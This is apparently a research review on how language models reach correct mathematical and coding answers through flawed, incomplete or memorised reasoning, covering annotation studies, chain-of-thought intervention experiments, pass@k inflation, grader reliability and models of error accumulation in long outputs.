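Some solutions contain no false statement but omit something the argument needs. Commonly, the model generalises a pattern from a few examples without proving it. When straight lines join every pair of points on a circle, the largest possible number of regions inside the circle is 1, 2, 4 and 8 for one, two, three and four points. A model that concludes that the number always doubles will correctly answer 16 for five points. For six points it will answer 32, but the correct number is 31.

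A competition problem in *Curing Miracle Steps* is to find how many pairs of positive numbers satisfy (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab. Claude Sonnet 4 found a valid pair by trial, tried some others that failed, and declared that there was only one. This is true, but the trials don't prove it. The average of two positive numbers is never smaller than the square root of their product, and applying this rule to each bracket shows that the left side is at least 32ab. The two sides are equal only if 2a = 1, b = 1 and 2a = b, so the only pair is a = 1/2 and b = 1, and the proof gives the same answer as the trials, 1.

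Models also apply an operation without checking that it is allowed. Suppose a problem asks for the largest x with x² = 2x. Dividing both sides by x gives x = 2, which is correct. But the division is valid only if x is not zero, and it discards the solution x = 0. If the problem had asked how many solutions there are, the same step would have produced the wrong answer.

A model can also reach a correct answer by making an unproved assumption that holds for the problem at hand. Asked for the largest area of a triangle with a perimeter of 12, a model may assume that all three sides equal 4 and calculate 4√3. The answer is correct because the triangle with the largest area is equilateral, but the model has skipped the only difficult part of the problem, which is proving that fact.

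### Coincidences and recalled answers

An invalid method can still give the right number. Striking out the sixes in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is correct, but doing the same to 26/63 gives the wrong value, 2/3.

The way a problem asks for its answer can make coincidences more likely. When the answer is a fraction m/n, competition problems often ask for m + n so that the final answer is a whole number. One solution in *Curing Miracle Steps* used faulty logic to get a probability of 9/20, when the correct probability was 7/22. The problem asked for m + n, which is 29 for both fractions.

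In another solution, the model set up a wrong equation, solved it to get x = −827, and then stated the correct value, x = 73, with no step connecting the two. *Curing Miracle Steps* is named after such jumps, in which the right expression appears without a derivation. In some cases, the model may have recalled or guessed the answer and attached it to a derivation that had already failed.

The paper sorted the flaws of a four-billion-parameter model trained on zero-one rewards for final answers. The model wrote four responses to each of 170 problems from four mathematics benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the categories from these responses, and four human annotators then examined the solutions and revised the scheme. They recorded 131 flaws:

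| Category in the paper | What happens | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | The model skips a check, such as x ≠ 0, and gets away with it | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | An invalid method gives the right number | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | The model infers a true rule from a few cases | 21 |
| Miracle steps | The right expression appears without a derivation | 21 |
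| Unverified assumptions | An unproved assumption happens to fit the problem | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | The error does not affect the answer | 15 |

A single response can contain several of these flaws. In one, the model had to find all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation. After two failed guesses, it suddenly proposed the correct pair, tested it only for n = 1, and then relied on a miscalculation to claim that no other pair works. In this sample, missing checks, premature generalisations and unproved assumptions account for 73 of the 131 flaws.

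### The case for memory

To find out where the miracle steps come from, the paper had the model answer without any reasoning. Beam search, which keeps the most probable partial outputs at each step, produced the model's top 64 candidate answers to each problem. The correct answer was among them for 33 to 73 per cent of the problems, depending on the benchmark. The rate was 83 per cent for problems whose solutions had contained miracle steps and 63 per cent for those whose solutions had other flaws.

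The paper considers three explanations besides memory. The competition problems do not seem easy enough to solve without written reasoning, since the model solved fewer than 20 per cent of them on a single attempt even when it could reason. Blind guessing would rarely succeed, since AIME answers range from 0 to 999 and those in OlympiadBench include formulas and functions. The paper also doubts that the main cause is the model using cues in the problem to narrow the range of answers, because recall was about as high on OlympiadBench, where far more answers are possible. It concludes that the model probably saw many of the answers when it was first trained on general text.

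Memorisation is a plausible explanation, but the probe does not establish it. Counting an answer as recalled if it appears anywhere in a list of 64 candidates is generous. The printed candidates also suggest that the model used the problem to some extent. For an AIME problem with the answer 468, 12 of the 13 candidates shown are multiples of 13, which looks more like an informed guess at the form of the answer than a memory of it. The paper calls the link between miracle steps and memorisation correlational. All four benchmarks are older than the model. A sharper test would use problems written after its training, where the recall rate should fall steeply if memorisation is the explanation.

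The paper also tested stronger models on 32 questions. The small model had answered each of them correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but always with flawed reasoning. Each of the stronger models responded once per question, and human annotators examined the solutions:

| Model | Correct answers | With flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 29 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 26 | 11 |
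| o4-mini | 25 | 12 |

These models are from 2025, and the rates do not apply to ordinary problems because the questions were chosen to provoke such failures. The result for o4-mini is also hard to interpret because the model tends to leave out steps, and annotators could not always tell an omission from an error. Still, the table shows that stronger models can have the same kinds of flaw. In one question, corners D, E, C and F of two rectangles lie on the same line, and every model ignored the different possible orders of the corners.

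### Harmless detours and invalid arguments

Two solutions to one problem in *Curing Miracle Steps* show how much these flaws differ in seriousness. The problem describes a process that reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and then reflects it in the y-axis. After six applications the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started.

One model worked backwards but counted each of the process's three parts as a whole application, so it undid only two applications instead of six. Its answer, (−7, −1), was still correct because the process happens to return every point to its original position after two applications. This property appears nowhere in the model's solution, and the same method would fail for most other processes.

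A model with different training proved that two applications cancel out, concluded that six change nothing, and gave the same answer. It then added an unnecessary check, in which it wrote the point (7, 3) as (7, 1). This solution also contains a false statement, but the proof is complete without the check.

Solutions that reach a correct answer despite a flaw differ in how much repair they need. A slip that the model has already corrected needs none, and a missing check that x is not zero needs one more line. A pattern inferred from three cases needs a full proof, which may be most of the work, and an answer recalled from memory needs an entire solution. An outcome reward gives all of them the same score. The number of correct answers reported to have flawed solutions depends on which of these cases the annotators count.

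### Whether the written steps produce the answer

The steps a model writes might not cause its answer, whether or not they justify it. The model might compute the answer internally, with little influence from the text. Researchers test this by changing the text and checking whether the answer changes.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, took 600 competition problems that nine open reasoning models could all solve. They cut each model's own chain of thought at five different points, altered it there and had the model continue eight times. Some alterations added a wrong step or a false mathematical fact, and others inserted random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. In most settings nearly all problems still ended in the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations. After a false fact, for example,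 one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the problem.

A model can therefore still reach a correct answer after a wrong sentence, at least on problems within its ability. The text still matters, because the models recovered by writing more of it. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph lengthened every model's reasoning by more than half. Paraphrasing the reasoning so far caused the most consistent drop in accuracy, even though it left the meaning intact. The paraphrase removed many expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the more confident style, often with much shorter reasoning.

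Changing a single step usually has little effect on the answer. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) attributes this to redundancy, since the model can recover the same information from other steps. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), replacing a random step with text from another problem lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. The replacement made no measurable difference for one class of steps that the paper's software had flagged. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) calls steps with minimal influence on the answer "decorative", and looks for them by slightly changing the numbers in the text.

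Such tests can underestimate a step's importance. *Thought Branches* (Macar, 2025) points out that a model may write a deleted step again when it continues. Resampling the continuation many times shows whether the content is gone. By this measure, some statements of the plan were hard to remove but had large effects when absent.

Valmeekam and colleagues replaced the reasoning throughout a model's training data by giving each maze the search record of an unrelated maze. On one type of maze, the model trained on these mismatched pairs found a correct route 83.3 per cent of the time, compared with 79.9 per cent for a model trained on the right records and 10.0 per cent for one trained on routes alone. Here the model benefited from writing a search record before the route, even though the record's content had nothing to do with the maze.

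Puduppully and colleagues did the same with school-style problems and got a different result. The model with mismatched solutions answered 82 per cent of the problems within its training range, which sounds impressive until one compares it with the 88 per cent of a model that wrote no steps at all. Most of those problems were short. At 15 operations the rates were:

| Solutions in the training data | Correct answers at 15 operations |
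|---|---|
| Valid | 98.8% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 74.9% |
| None, answer only | 24.7% |
| From other problems | 19.9% |

Puduppully and colleagues suggest that longer problems require more successive calculations than a model can do without writing, so the content of the steps begins to matter. But even the unreadable opening sentences of the scrambled solutions still contain names and values. In one example the model later used two correct values from them, so a text can help a model calculate even if nobody could follow it as an argument.

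How closely a model's answer follows its written reasoning also depends on what that reasoning records. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, trained models to solve equations such as 2x + 13 = 33. Some models wrote out the current equation after every operation, while others listed only the operations, such as "subtract 13 from both sides". The models that wrote out each equation were right 97 per cent of the time, and without interference they never reached a correct answer through wrong steps. The models that listed only operations were right 59 per cent of the time, hardly better than models with no reasoning, and 16.6 per cent of their correct answers had wrong steps.

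Nadgir and colleagues then inserted random operations into the reasoning. The share of correct answers with wrong steps rose as high as 35 per cent for the models that listed only operations, but stayed at or below 3 per cent for those that wrote out each equation. However, the models that wrote out equations lost more accuracy, because an error in one equation tended to carry into the next. A wrong step is more likely to make an answer wrong if the answer depends on the written steps.

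Larger models also rely on what they have written, but mainly on the recent part. When Nadgir and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B only the problem and the last 400 tokens of its reasoning on MATH-500, it kept 75 per cent of its normal accuracy. With 400 tokens picked at random from the earlier reasoning instead, it kept 2 per cent. An early mistake can therefore lose its influence once the model has restated the correct value later.

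## How often correct answers rest on flawed reasoning

Suppose that a model reasons soundly about a problem with probability q, and that its answer is then correct with probability a, which is close to 1. If its reasoning is unsound, the answer is still correct with probability b. Sound reasoning therefore produces correct answers at a rate of qa and unsound reasoning at a rate of (1 − q)b, so the flawed share of the correct answers is

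(1 − q)b / (qa + (1 − q)b).

These examples assume that sound reasoning always reaches the right answer (a = 1). On a problem of medium difficulty, half of attempts might be sound (q = 0.5), and unsound attempts might reach the right answer 20 per cent of the time (b = 0.2). The share of correct answers that rest on flawed reasoning is then 0.1/0.6, or 17 per cent. On a harder problem, q and b might both be 0.1. Unsound reasoning is then half as likely to reach the right answer, but the share rises to 0.09/0.19, or 47 per cent, because there are nine unsound attempts for every sound one.

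The software-checked word problems of Puduppully and colleagues show this effect. As problems grew from 15 to 23 operations, the accuracy of the model trained on valid solutions fell from 98.8 to 58.0 per cent, and the flawed share of its correct answers rose from 0.5 to 31.6 per cent. If every wrong answer came from an invalid solution, about 30 per cent of invalid solutions reached the right answer at both lengths, while valid solutions fell from about 98 to 40 per cent of all attempts.

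### Solutions by the models of 2024

Finding flawed reasoning in ordinary mathematics requires somebody to read the solutions. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics look for the earliest wrong step in each of 3,400 solutions, which were generated by twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families. Three experts checked each solution independently. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three gave the same verdict. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH and two collections of mostly olympiad-level problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH.

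| Problem set | Correct answers examined | With a wrong step | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

Zheng and colleagues chose equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, so their sample can't be used to estimate the models' accuracy. This doesn't distort the shares in the table, which concern only the correct answers. The sample includes both weaker and stronger models, so the table describes a mix of models. No model stood out as especially prone to flawed solutions, and the rate was higher on harder problems for all of them.

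The discarded solutions matter more. Zheng and colleagues dropped a solution when no three of five experts agreed on it, which removed about 30 per cent of the material. Agreement is harder to reach on a flawed solution, because experts who find an error must also agree on which step is the first wrong one. On Omni-MATH, the first three experts agreed on 80.1 per cent of the solutions finally classed as error-free, but on only 47.8 per cent of those classed as having errors (which include solutions with wrong answers). The discards therefore probably removed more flawed solutions than sound ones, and the true shares may have been higher than the table suggests.

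The broad definition of an error raises these figures. It covers false calculations and invalid deductions, but also missing conditions or justifications that affect the solution's validity. The 51.8 per cent share can therefore include correct answers whose reasoning was incomplete but contained no false statement.

### More samples, more accidents

Wang and colleagues asked whether sampling more responses solves the problem. They drew as many as 256 responses per problem from open models and had a reward model pick the best one, or used its scores to weight a vote among the answers. They also tried two search methods that build a solution step by step. Annotators then read the selected responses and rejected a correct answer if the solution skipped essential steps, reasoned illogically, miscalculated or misunderstood a concept. This gives two accuracies, related by

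manual accuracy = automatic accuracy × (1 − flawed share).

Both generally rose with the number of samples, but a gap remained between them at every sample size. In one solution to an AIME problem, Llama-3.1-70B described what it would calculate in seven steps under headings, calculated nothing, and gave the correct answer, 245. On AIME, the model had a higher flawed share than a specialised mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, mainly because it skipped more steps and made more logical errors.

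The share of correct answers that rested on flawed reasoning was highest for pass@k with many samples, because a large k gives the model many chances to reach the right answer by a rare accident. Suppose a model can solve half the problems in a test, each with probability 0.5 per attempt. It can't solve the other half, but reaches the right answer by unsound reasoning in 2 per cent of attempts.

| k | pass@k | Problems with at least one sound solution |
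|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.0% | 25.0% |
| 16 | 63.8% | 50.0% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50.0% |

With 256 samples, the model appears able to solve nearly every problem, but half of those successes are accidental. The model solves the problems it can really solve within a few attempts, so all later gains come from problems on which correct answers are rare. A larger share of the correct answers to those problems rests on flawed reasoning.

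Correct answers reached through flawed reasoning inflate pass@k more than the accuracy of a single response selected by a reward model. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k responses has the correct answer, while the reward model would have to select the flawed response. Wang and colleagues compared the two measures on AIME problems with Qwen2.5-Math-72B. Automatic grading put pass@k far above the accuracy of the selected responses, but manual grading narrowed the difference considerably. Researchers often read the difference under automatic grading as ability that better selection or further training could bring out, but the model lacks some of that ability.

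### Reasoning models

*Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested two early models that write long chains of thought, a kind of model Wang and colleagues did not test. Both models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, were trained on outcome rewards. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience graded the solutions, and each label went through three rounds of review by different annotators. On 146 problems with a definite answer, the models answered 80.1 per cent correctly but reasoned soundly on only 39.7 per cent, so about half of the correct answers rested on flawed reasoning.

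The last column below follows from the paper's counts and estimates b, the chance that unsound reasoning still gives the right answer:

| Source of the problems | Correct answers | Of these, sound | Flawed share | Unsound solutions with the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMathReasoning, a training set | 52 of 56 | 30 | 42.3% | 22 of 26 (85%) |
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | 52 of 59 | 28 | 46.2% | 24 of 31 (77%) |
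| International Mathematical Olympiad | 13 of 31 | 0 | 100% | 13 of 31 (42%) |

The paper's text gives 57.7 per cent as the share of OpenMathReasoning solutions that are flawed, but its table gives the same figure as the share of correct answers with sound reasoning. On the hardest problems, unsound reasoning led to the right answer about half as often as on the easiest, and all thirteen correct answers rested on flawed reasoning. Thirteen answers are too few for a precise rate, but the direction is what the formula predicts.

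The 85 per cent figure is surprisingly high. Arithmetic accidents could hardly explain so many correct answers, so many of these models probably produced the right idea, or at least the right pattern, without justifying it. The first error on Guo and colleagues' list is inferring the answer from examples.

These older rates no longer describe the strongest models. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) gave newer models 382 competition problems with definite answers and required both the answer and a full proof. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, checked the answer first and then whether every step followed from the previous ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, passed both checks on 93.4 per cent of the problems, compared with 86.3 per cent for GPT-5.4, 72.0 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 29.3 per cent for Qwen3.5-397B.

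The failures include both wrong answers and correct answers without a complete justification, so the failure rate is an upper limit on the share of correct answers that are flawed. By this check, at most 6.6 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's correct answers lacked a complete justification, and the share would be that high only if the model answered every problem correctly. The limit for GPT-5.4 is 13.7 per cent. For Qwen3.5-397B it is about 71 per cent, which is too high to be informative.

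The checking model was somewhat permissive, so the limits above could be a few points too low. Petrov and colleagues compared its verdicts on 200 solutions with those of GPT-5.4 and settled the disagreements by hand. They found that it had wrongly accepted ten solutions that omitted an important step and wrongly rejected three. The answer check alone agreed with GPT-5.4's verdict on the full proof only 73.0 per cent of the time, compared with 91.5 per cent for both checks together. Across a mixture of current models, a correct answer is therefore still a rather poor guide to whether the solution is sound.

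### Harder questions and shortcuts

Correct answers rest on flawed reasoning more often when the questions are harder. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measured what they call solution hacking, in which a model gets the correct answer by a shortcut instead of the reasoning the problem is meant to test. The shortcut might be a guess, a numerical search or a formula stated without derivation. The rate was 2.2 per cent on common mathematics problems, 28.3 per cent on olympiad-level problems and 37.4 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many disciplines.

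Among frontier models, hacks made up between 8.2 and 44.1 per cent of the correct answers. The difference between models can change their ranking:

| Model | Accuracy | Hacks among correct answers | Accuracy without hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |

A solution can be a hack and still be valid. One problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the search replaces the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so the match proves that the answer is right. The reasoning is therefore valid, although the solution is a poor measure of skill in number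 theory.

The rates that Ren and colleagues report are not necessarily lower bounds. They describe them that way because their detector, a panel of language models, found only 61 per cent of the hacks that experts had confirmed in a set of 300 solutions. But the experts had found hacks in 35.2 per cent of the set and the detector flagged 32.4 per cent, so about a third of its flags must have been false alarms. Ren and colleagues had also built the set to contain many hacks. Where hacks are rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the flags, so a low rate such as Kimi-K3's could easily be too high.

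The models' use of shortcuts also depends on their instructions. On a difficult set of mathematics problems, Ren and colleagues told a model to avoid shortcuts and to abstain if it had no valid derivation. Accuracy fell from 50.6 to 37.3 per cent, and the model abstained on 27.3 per cent of the problems. The share of answers that were both correct and free of hacks fell less, from 41.2 to 35.2 per cent, so more than half of the lost accuracy had come from hacks. Under a zero-one reward, a wrong guess scores no worse than abstaining, so the reward favours the original behaviour.

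### When the task is a proof

Failure rates on proof tasks show how often models fail to write a complete argument. They don't show how often correct answers rest on flawed reasoning, because a proof task has no separate answer that can be right while the argument is wrong. In *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts graded more than 1,300 proofs that five models from 2025 wrote for university-level statements. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1, which allows minor gaps in the exposition. Overall, 67.7 per cent of proofs passed, including 86.4 per cent of those by Gemini 3.0 Pro and 76.8 per cent of those by GPT-5 Pro. A model that repeatedly failed to return any proof received a zero, so some of the failures are technical.

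An average over all subjects hides large differences between them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed every problem about ordinary differential equations, where a standard procedure often suffices, but only 27.3 per cent of those in combinatorics, where a proof often requires constructing something new.

In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had models write proofs in a very simple formal language so that a program, rather than a person, could grade them. The program tolerates small slips of form and finds the first real error. OpenAI's o4-mini, which had scored 99.5 per cent on the 2025 AIME, wrote valid proofs for only 6 per cent of the problems in one of the harder sets, while the related model o3 did so for 22 per cent. Models also often wrote an invalid inference in a proof but rejected the same inference when shown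 it in isolation, so a model may write a step that it can identify as invalid.

### What counts as a flaw, and who finds it

Results vary between studies partly because the studies define flaws differently. Wang and colleagues count skipped steps as flaws but let annotators overlook minor errors that do not affect the answer. One of their examples shows how hard that rule is to apply. The task was to find the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1, which is about 3.85. The model calculated 3.32 and correctly answered 3. Wang and colleagues present this as a flawed solution, although the error did not affect the answer.

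Omissions are even harder to judge, because they depend on how much the model writes. When Petrov and colleagues told models to be as brief as possible, GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rate dropped by 31.7 percentage points. The median drop across models was 10.9 points, mainly because models skipped important steps or asserted them without proof. GPT-5.6 Sol could evidently justify many of these answers when it was allowed to write more. A gap in a short solution is therefore weak evidence that the model could not fill it, though the written argument is still incomplete.

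Some models do not reveal their chain of thought, and Petrov and colleagues graded only the final response that users see. A model could find an answer by trial and error in its hidden reasoning and then write a clean proof, or it could reason soundly and summarise badly. In training, the zero-one score applies to the whole rollout, including the hidden reasoning, but grades of the final response do not measure how often that reasoning is unsound.

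Human graders have difficulties of their own. Zheng and colleagues first asked their experts to work without reference solutions, but the experts hesitated when they were unsure how to solve the problem, so they received the solutions after all. Knowing that an answer is correct could make a grader more forgiving of the steps before it. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*

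 (2026) proposes a remedy: two annotators first judge the reasoning with the answer hidden, then uncover the answer and judge whether it follows.

Language models are cheaper graders, but they miss many errors. Zheng and colleagues scored them by the harmonic mean of their accuracy on solutions with an error and their accuracy on solutions without one. GPT-4o scored 61.9 and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 87.9. Newer models still miss errors in harder material. Gonzalez and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 Pro accepted 38.0 per cent of the proofs that experts had rejected, and Llama 4 Maverick accepted 74.8 per cent. Several models were too lenient in combinatorics and too harsh in complex analysis, where experts accept standard steps without a derivation, so no single adjustment would correct their scores.

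## How much of a program has to be right

Some tokens in a program have to be right, but many others don't. The common view that every token matters comes from cases like an extra bracket, where a Python interpreter won't run the program however good the rest of it is. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026) puts this view more carefully, noting that code needs strict syntactic validity, so an uncertain choice early in a response can lead to a program that doesn't compile or doesn't work.

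### One function and eight edits

This function counts the exam scores that are at least 50:

```python
def count_passes(scores):
    # a pass is 50 or more
    total = 0
    for x in scores:
        if x >= 50:
            total += 1
    return total
```

Suppose that the test suite has two tests. The list [30, 80, 90] should return 2, and [10, 20] should return 0.

| Edit | Effect | Tests passed |
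|---|---|---|
| Delete the colon after `in scores` | Python cannot parse the program | 0 of 2 |
| Write `score` for `scores` in the loop | Every call raises an error, because the name does not exist | 0 of 2 |
| Write `totl` for `total` in `total += 1` | A call raises an error once it meets a score of 50 or more | 1 of 2 |
| Write `>` for `>=` | A score of exactly 50 no longer counts | 2 of 2 |
| Write `50.0` for `50` | None | 2 of 2 |
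| Write "fail" for "pass" in the comment | None | 2 of 2 |
| Write `k` for `total` in all three places | None | 2 of 2 |
| Write `total = total + 1` for `total += 1` | None | 2 of 2 |

Three of the edits reduce the reward to zero, and four leave it unchanged. The change from `>=` to `>` introduces a bug, which this weak test suite misses because none of its tests uses a score of 50.

The effect depends on the replacement as well as the position. Writing 50.0 for 50 changes nothing, but writing 85 makes the first test fail. A name matters if other code relies on it. The model can give the running total any name, provided that it uses the same name afterwards, but it must call the function `count_passes` because the tests use that name.

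*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) shows how much a function's name can affect whether a program is accepted. The MBPP benchmark's prompts leave out the function name that the tests expect. With 128 attempts per problem, a small model produced at least one accepted program for 12.45 per cent of the problems. In a new set of attempts, with the name included in the prompts, that share rose to 79.38 per cent.

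### One formula for mathematics and code

Suppose that a model makes an error at any given token with probability e, and that an error at token i changes the verdict with probability s_i. If the errors are independent, a response of n tokens succeeds with probability

(1 − e·s_1)(1 − e·s_2) … (1 − e·s_n),

or (1 − es)^n if s is the same for every token. The common view of code amounts to s = 1. A chain of thought has a much smaller s, because the model can correct an error later or never use the faulty result.

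With an error rate of one in a thousand tokens, the formula gives:

| Text | Tokens | s | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, every error fatal | 300 | 1 | 0.74 |
| Program, some errors harmless | 300 | 0.7 | 0.81 |
| Reasoning, every error fatal | 3,000 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Reasoning, most errors harmless | 3,000 | 0.05 | 0.86 |

These numbers are illustrative, not measured, but they show how lower sensitivity can offset greater length. The expected number of fatal errors is n × e × s, which is 0.21 for the program in the second row and 0.15 for the reasoning in the fourth. The reasoning is ten times as long but slightly safer, because each error in it is one-fourteenth as likely to be fatal.

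A response to a programming problem usually contains both reasoning and code. If 3,000 tokens of reasoning have a 0.86 chance of success and 300 tokens of code have a 0.81 chance, the whole response has a chance of 0.86 × 0.81, or about 0.70. For a mathematical response with the same reasoning and a three-token answer, the chance stays close to 0.86, even if every error in the answer is fatal.

The formula also gives the share of successful responses that contain an error. A response has no errors with probability (1 − e)^n, which is 0.74 for the program and 0.05 for the reasoning. Dividing this by the probability of success gives the share of successful responses that are error-free. About 9 per cent of the accepted programs therefore contain a harmless error, compared with 94 per cent of the successful chains of thought. The second figure includes every slip that the model corrects in the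 next sentence, so it is not an estimate of how many solutions with correct answers are flawed.

### Whether errors must accumulate

With s = 1, the formula becomes a well-known argument against language models. If one token in a hundred is wrong, a text of 100 tokens is free of errors only 37 per cent of the time, and longer texts soon have almost no chance. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) credits this argument to the computer scientist Yann LeCun and to Dziri and colleagues, and replies that errors are not spread evenly. A few key tokens carry most of the risk. With k key tokens, the probability of success is roughly

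(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k),

where e_non, the error rate of the other tokens, is much lower than e_key.

Longer texts may succeed more often than they would if risk were spread evenly, because the number of key tokens may grow more slowly than the text. Uneven risk by itself changes little. Suppose a text has 30 key tokens, each with an error rate of 1 per cent, and the rate for every other token is 0.01 per cent. At 300 tokens, the probability of success is 0.72. If the text grows to 3,000 tokens but still has only 30 key ones, the probability falls to 0.55. With the risk spread evenly, it would fall to about 0.04.

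Errors can also cause further errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gave models the plan and the knowledge for a long task, leaving them only to carry it out. Their accuracy per step still fell as the task went on, partly because a model is more likely to make a mistake when its earlier mistakes are in its context. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before acting had less of it.

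*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple approximation of this effect. If the error rate starts at q and each earlier error adds a constant c to it, the rate at step t is about q(1 + c)^(t−1). With c = 0.001, the rate at token 3,000 would be about 20 times the initial rate. The paper doesn't fit c to data, and the approximation breaks down as the rate approaches one.

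*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error, and derives from this that quality declines with length. The assumption is reasonable for an extra bracket in a finished program but false for a chain of thought, since reasoning models routinely correct themselves.

The most fundamental reply concerns e itself. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied learners that imitate an expert from recorded demonstrations. Training a language model to predict the next token of existing text is a special case. Let R be the largest possible total reward, H the number of steps, N the number of demonstrations and |Π| the number of policies the learner can choose from. The older analysis limited the learner's shortfall relative to the expert to something proportional to

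R × H × log|Π| / N.

For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, Foster and colleagues prove a limit proportional to

R × log|Π| / N.

The length H has gone. Under a zero-one reward, R is 1 however long the response is.

The compounding argument keeps the error rate per token, e, fixed as the text grows, but longer demonstrations also give the learner more to learn from. Language models are usually trained with the logarithmic loss, which adds up over all the tokens of a demonstration. A policy that deviates slightly from the expert at every token therefore becomes easier to rule out as demonstrations get longer. If training keeps the chance of an error somewhere in the response at 0.2, e must be about 0.0007 for 300 tokens and 0.00007 for 3,000.

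*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) restates the result for any quality score between 0 and 1, and gives the correctness of generated code as an example. The result therefore covers the case where any error reduces the score to 0.

The result has conditions:

- The total reward must not grow with the length of the response.
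- The learner must use the logarithmic loss.
- One of the policies available to the learner must match the expert exactly.
- The set of available policies must not become more complex as the text gets longer. Using the same parameters at every step achieves this, whereas learning a separate policy for each step brings the factor H back.

The third condition is the doubtful one for language models. Rohatgi and colleagues show that if no available policy matches the expert, errors can grow with length even when the best available policy is close. This can happen with any training method that adds up a loss over tokens. The guarantee also compares the learner only with its expert, so a model that imitates people who write buggy long programs may write them too. Foster and colleagues have refuted the claim that errors must accumulate, but errors may still accumulate in real models.

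### Random damage to working programs

Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) provide evidence on how large s is for a program in *Software Mutational Robustness*. They made random changes to 22 working programs, from sorting routines of about 35 lines to production software, and ran the programs' tests. Each change copied, deleted or swapped statements in the source code or instructions in the compiled code, always in a part that the tests execute. On average, 36.8 per cent of the changed versions still passed every test, and none of the 22 programs had a rate below 21.2 per cent.

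Weak tests account for some of these passes. When Schulte and colleagues checked only that a bubble sort compiled and ran without crashing, 84.8 per cent of its variants passed, compared with roughly a quarter under the proper tests. But even with tests that execute every statement, 26.7 per cent of the variants of the four sorting programs passed. Schulte and colleagues also examined 35 passing variants of the bubble sort by hand, and all of them sorted correctly. Twelve differed only in the spacing of their output, ten changed internal variables without affecting the result, and six did some redundant work.

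If 26.7 per cent of errors are harmless, s is about 0.73, close to the 0.7 in the table above. The agreement doesn't mean much, because random token edits would probably do more damage than these changes did. In the source code, the changes moved, copied or removed whole legal statements, so they could not leave an unmatched bracket or half a name.

Schulte and colleagues then changed an insertion sort repeatedly, keeping only the variants that passed the tests after each change. The original had fewer than 200 lines of compiled code, and they ended up with working programs 250 changes away from it. Without that selection, hardly any program would still work after so many changes. But a short program evidently has an enormous number of working variants, and a model only has to write one of them.

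### The errors that models make

Failing programs written by models rarely contain just one small mistake. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) collected 940 failing programs written by a model and counted the token edits between each program and the reference solution. The median was 59 edits, and only four programs were one edit away. On HumanEval, where the programs averaged 113 tokens, the median was 109 edits.

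These distances overstate how wrong the failing programs are, because a failing program may be much closer to some other correct program. A version of `count_passes` that uses Python's built-in `sum` but has `>` where it needs `>=` is many edits away from the loop above, but only one edit away from being correct. Still, distances this large suggest that many failures begin with a choice that shapes the whole program, such as the wrong algorithm. The formula describes such failures poorly because it assumes that slips are independent.

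Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, classified the errors in 86,726 programs that failed to compile or crashed. Seven models had written the programs in C++, Java, C and Rust. In C++, 56.6 per cent of the compilation errors were missing imports, where the program uses part of a library without the line that loads it. In Java and Rust, the most common compilation error was a value of the wrong type. Reading past the end of a list or array was a common cause of crashes in every language.

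A missing import is a small error, but the programs that had one usually had other errors too. When the models saw the error message and tried again, only 12.4 per cent of these programs went on to pass all their tests. In another 68.0 per cent, the import error disappeared but the program still failed.

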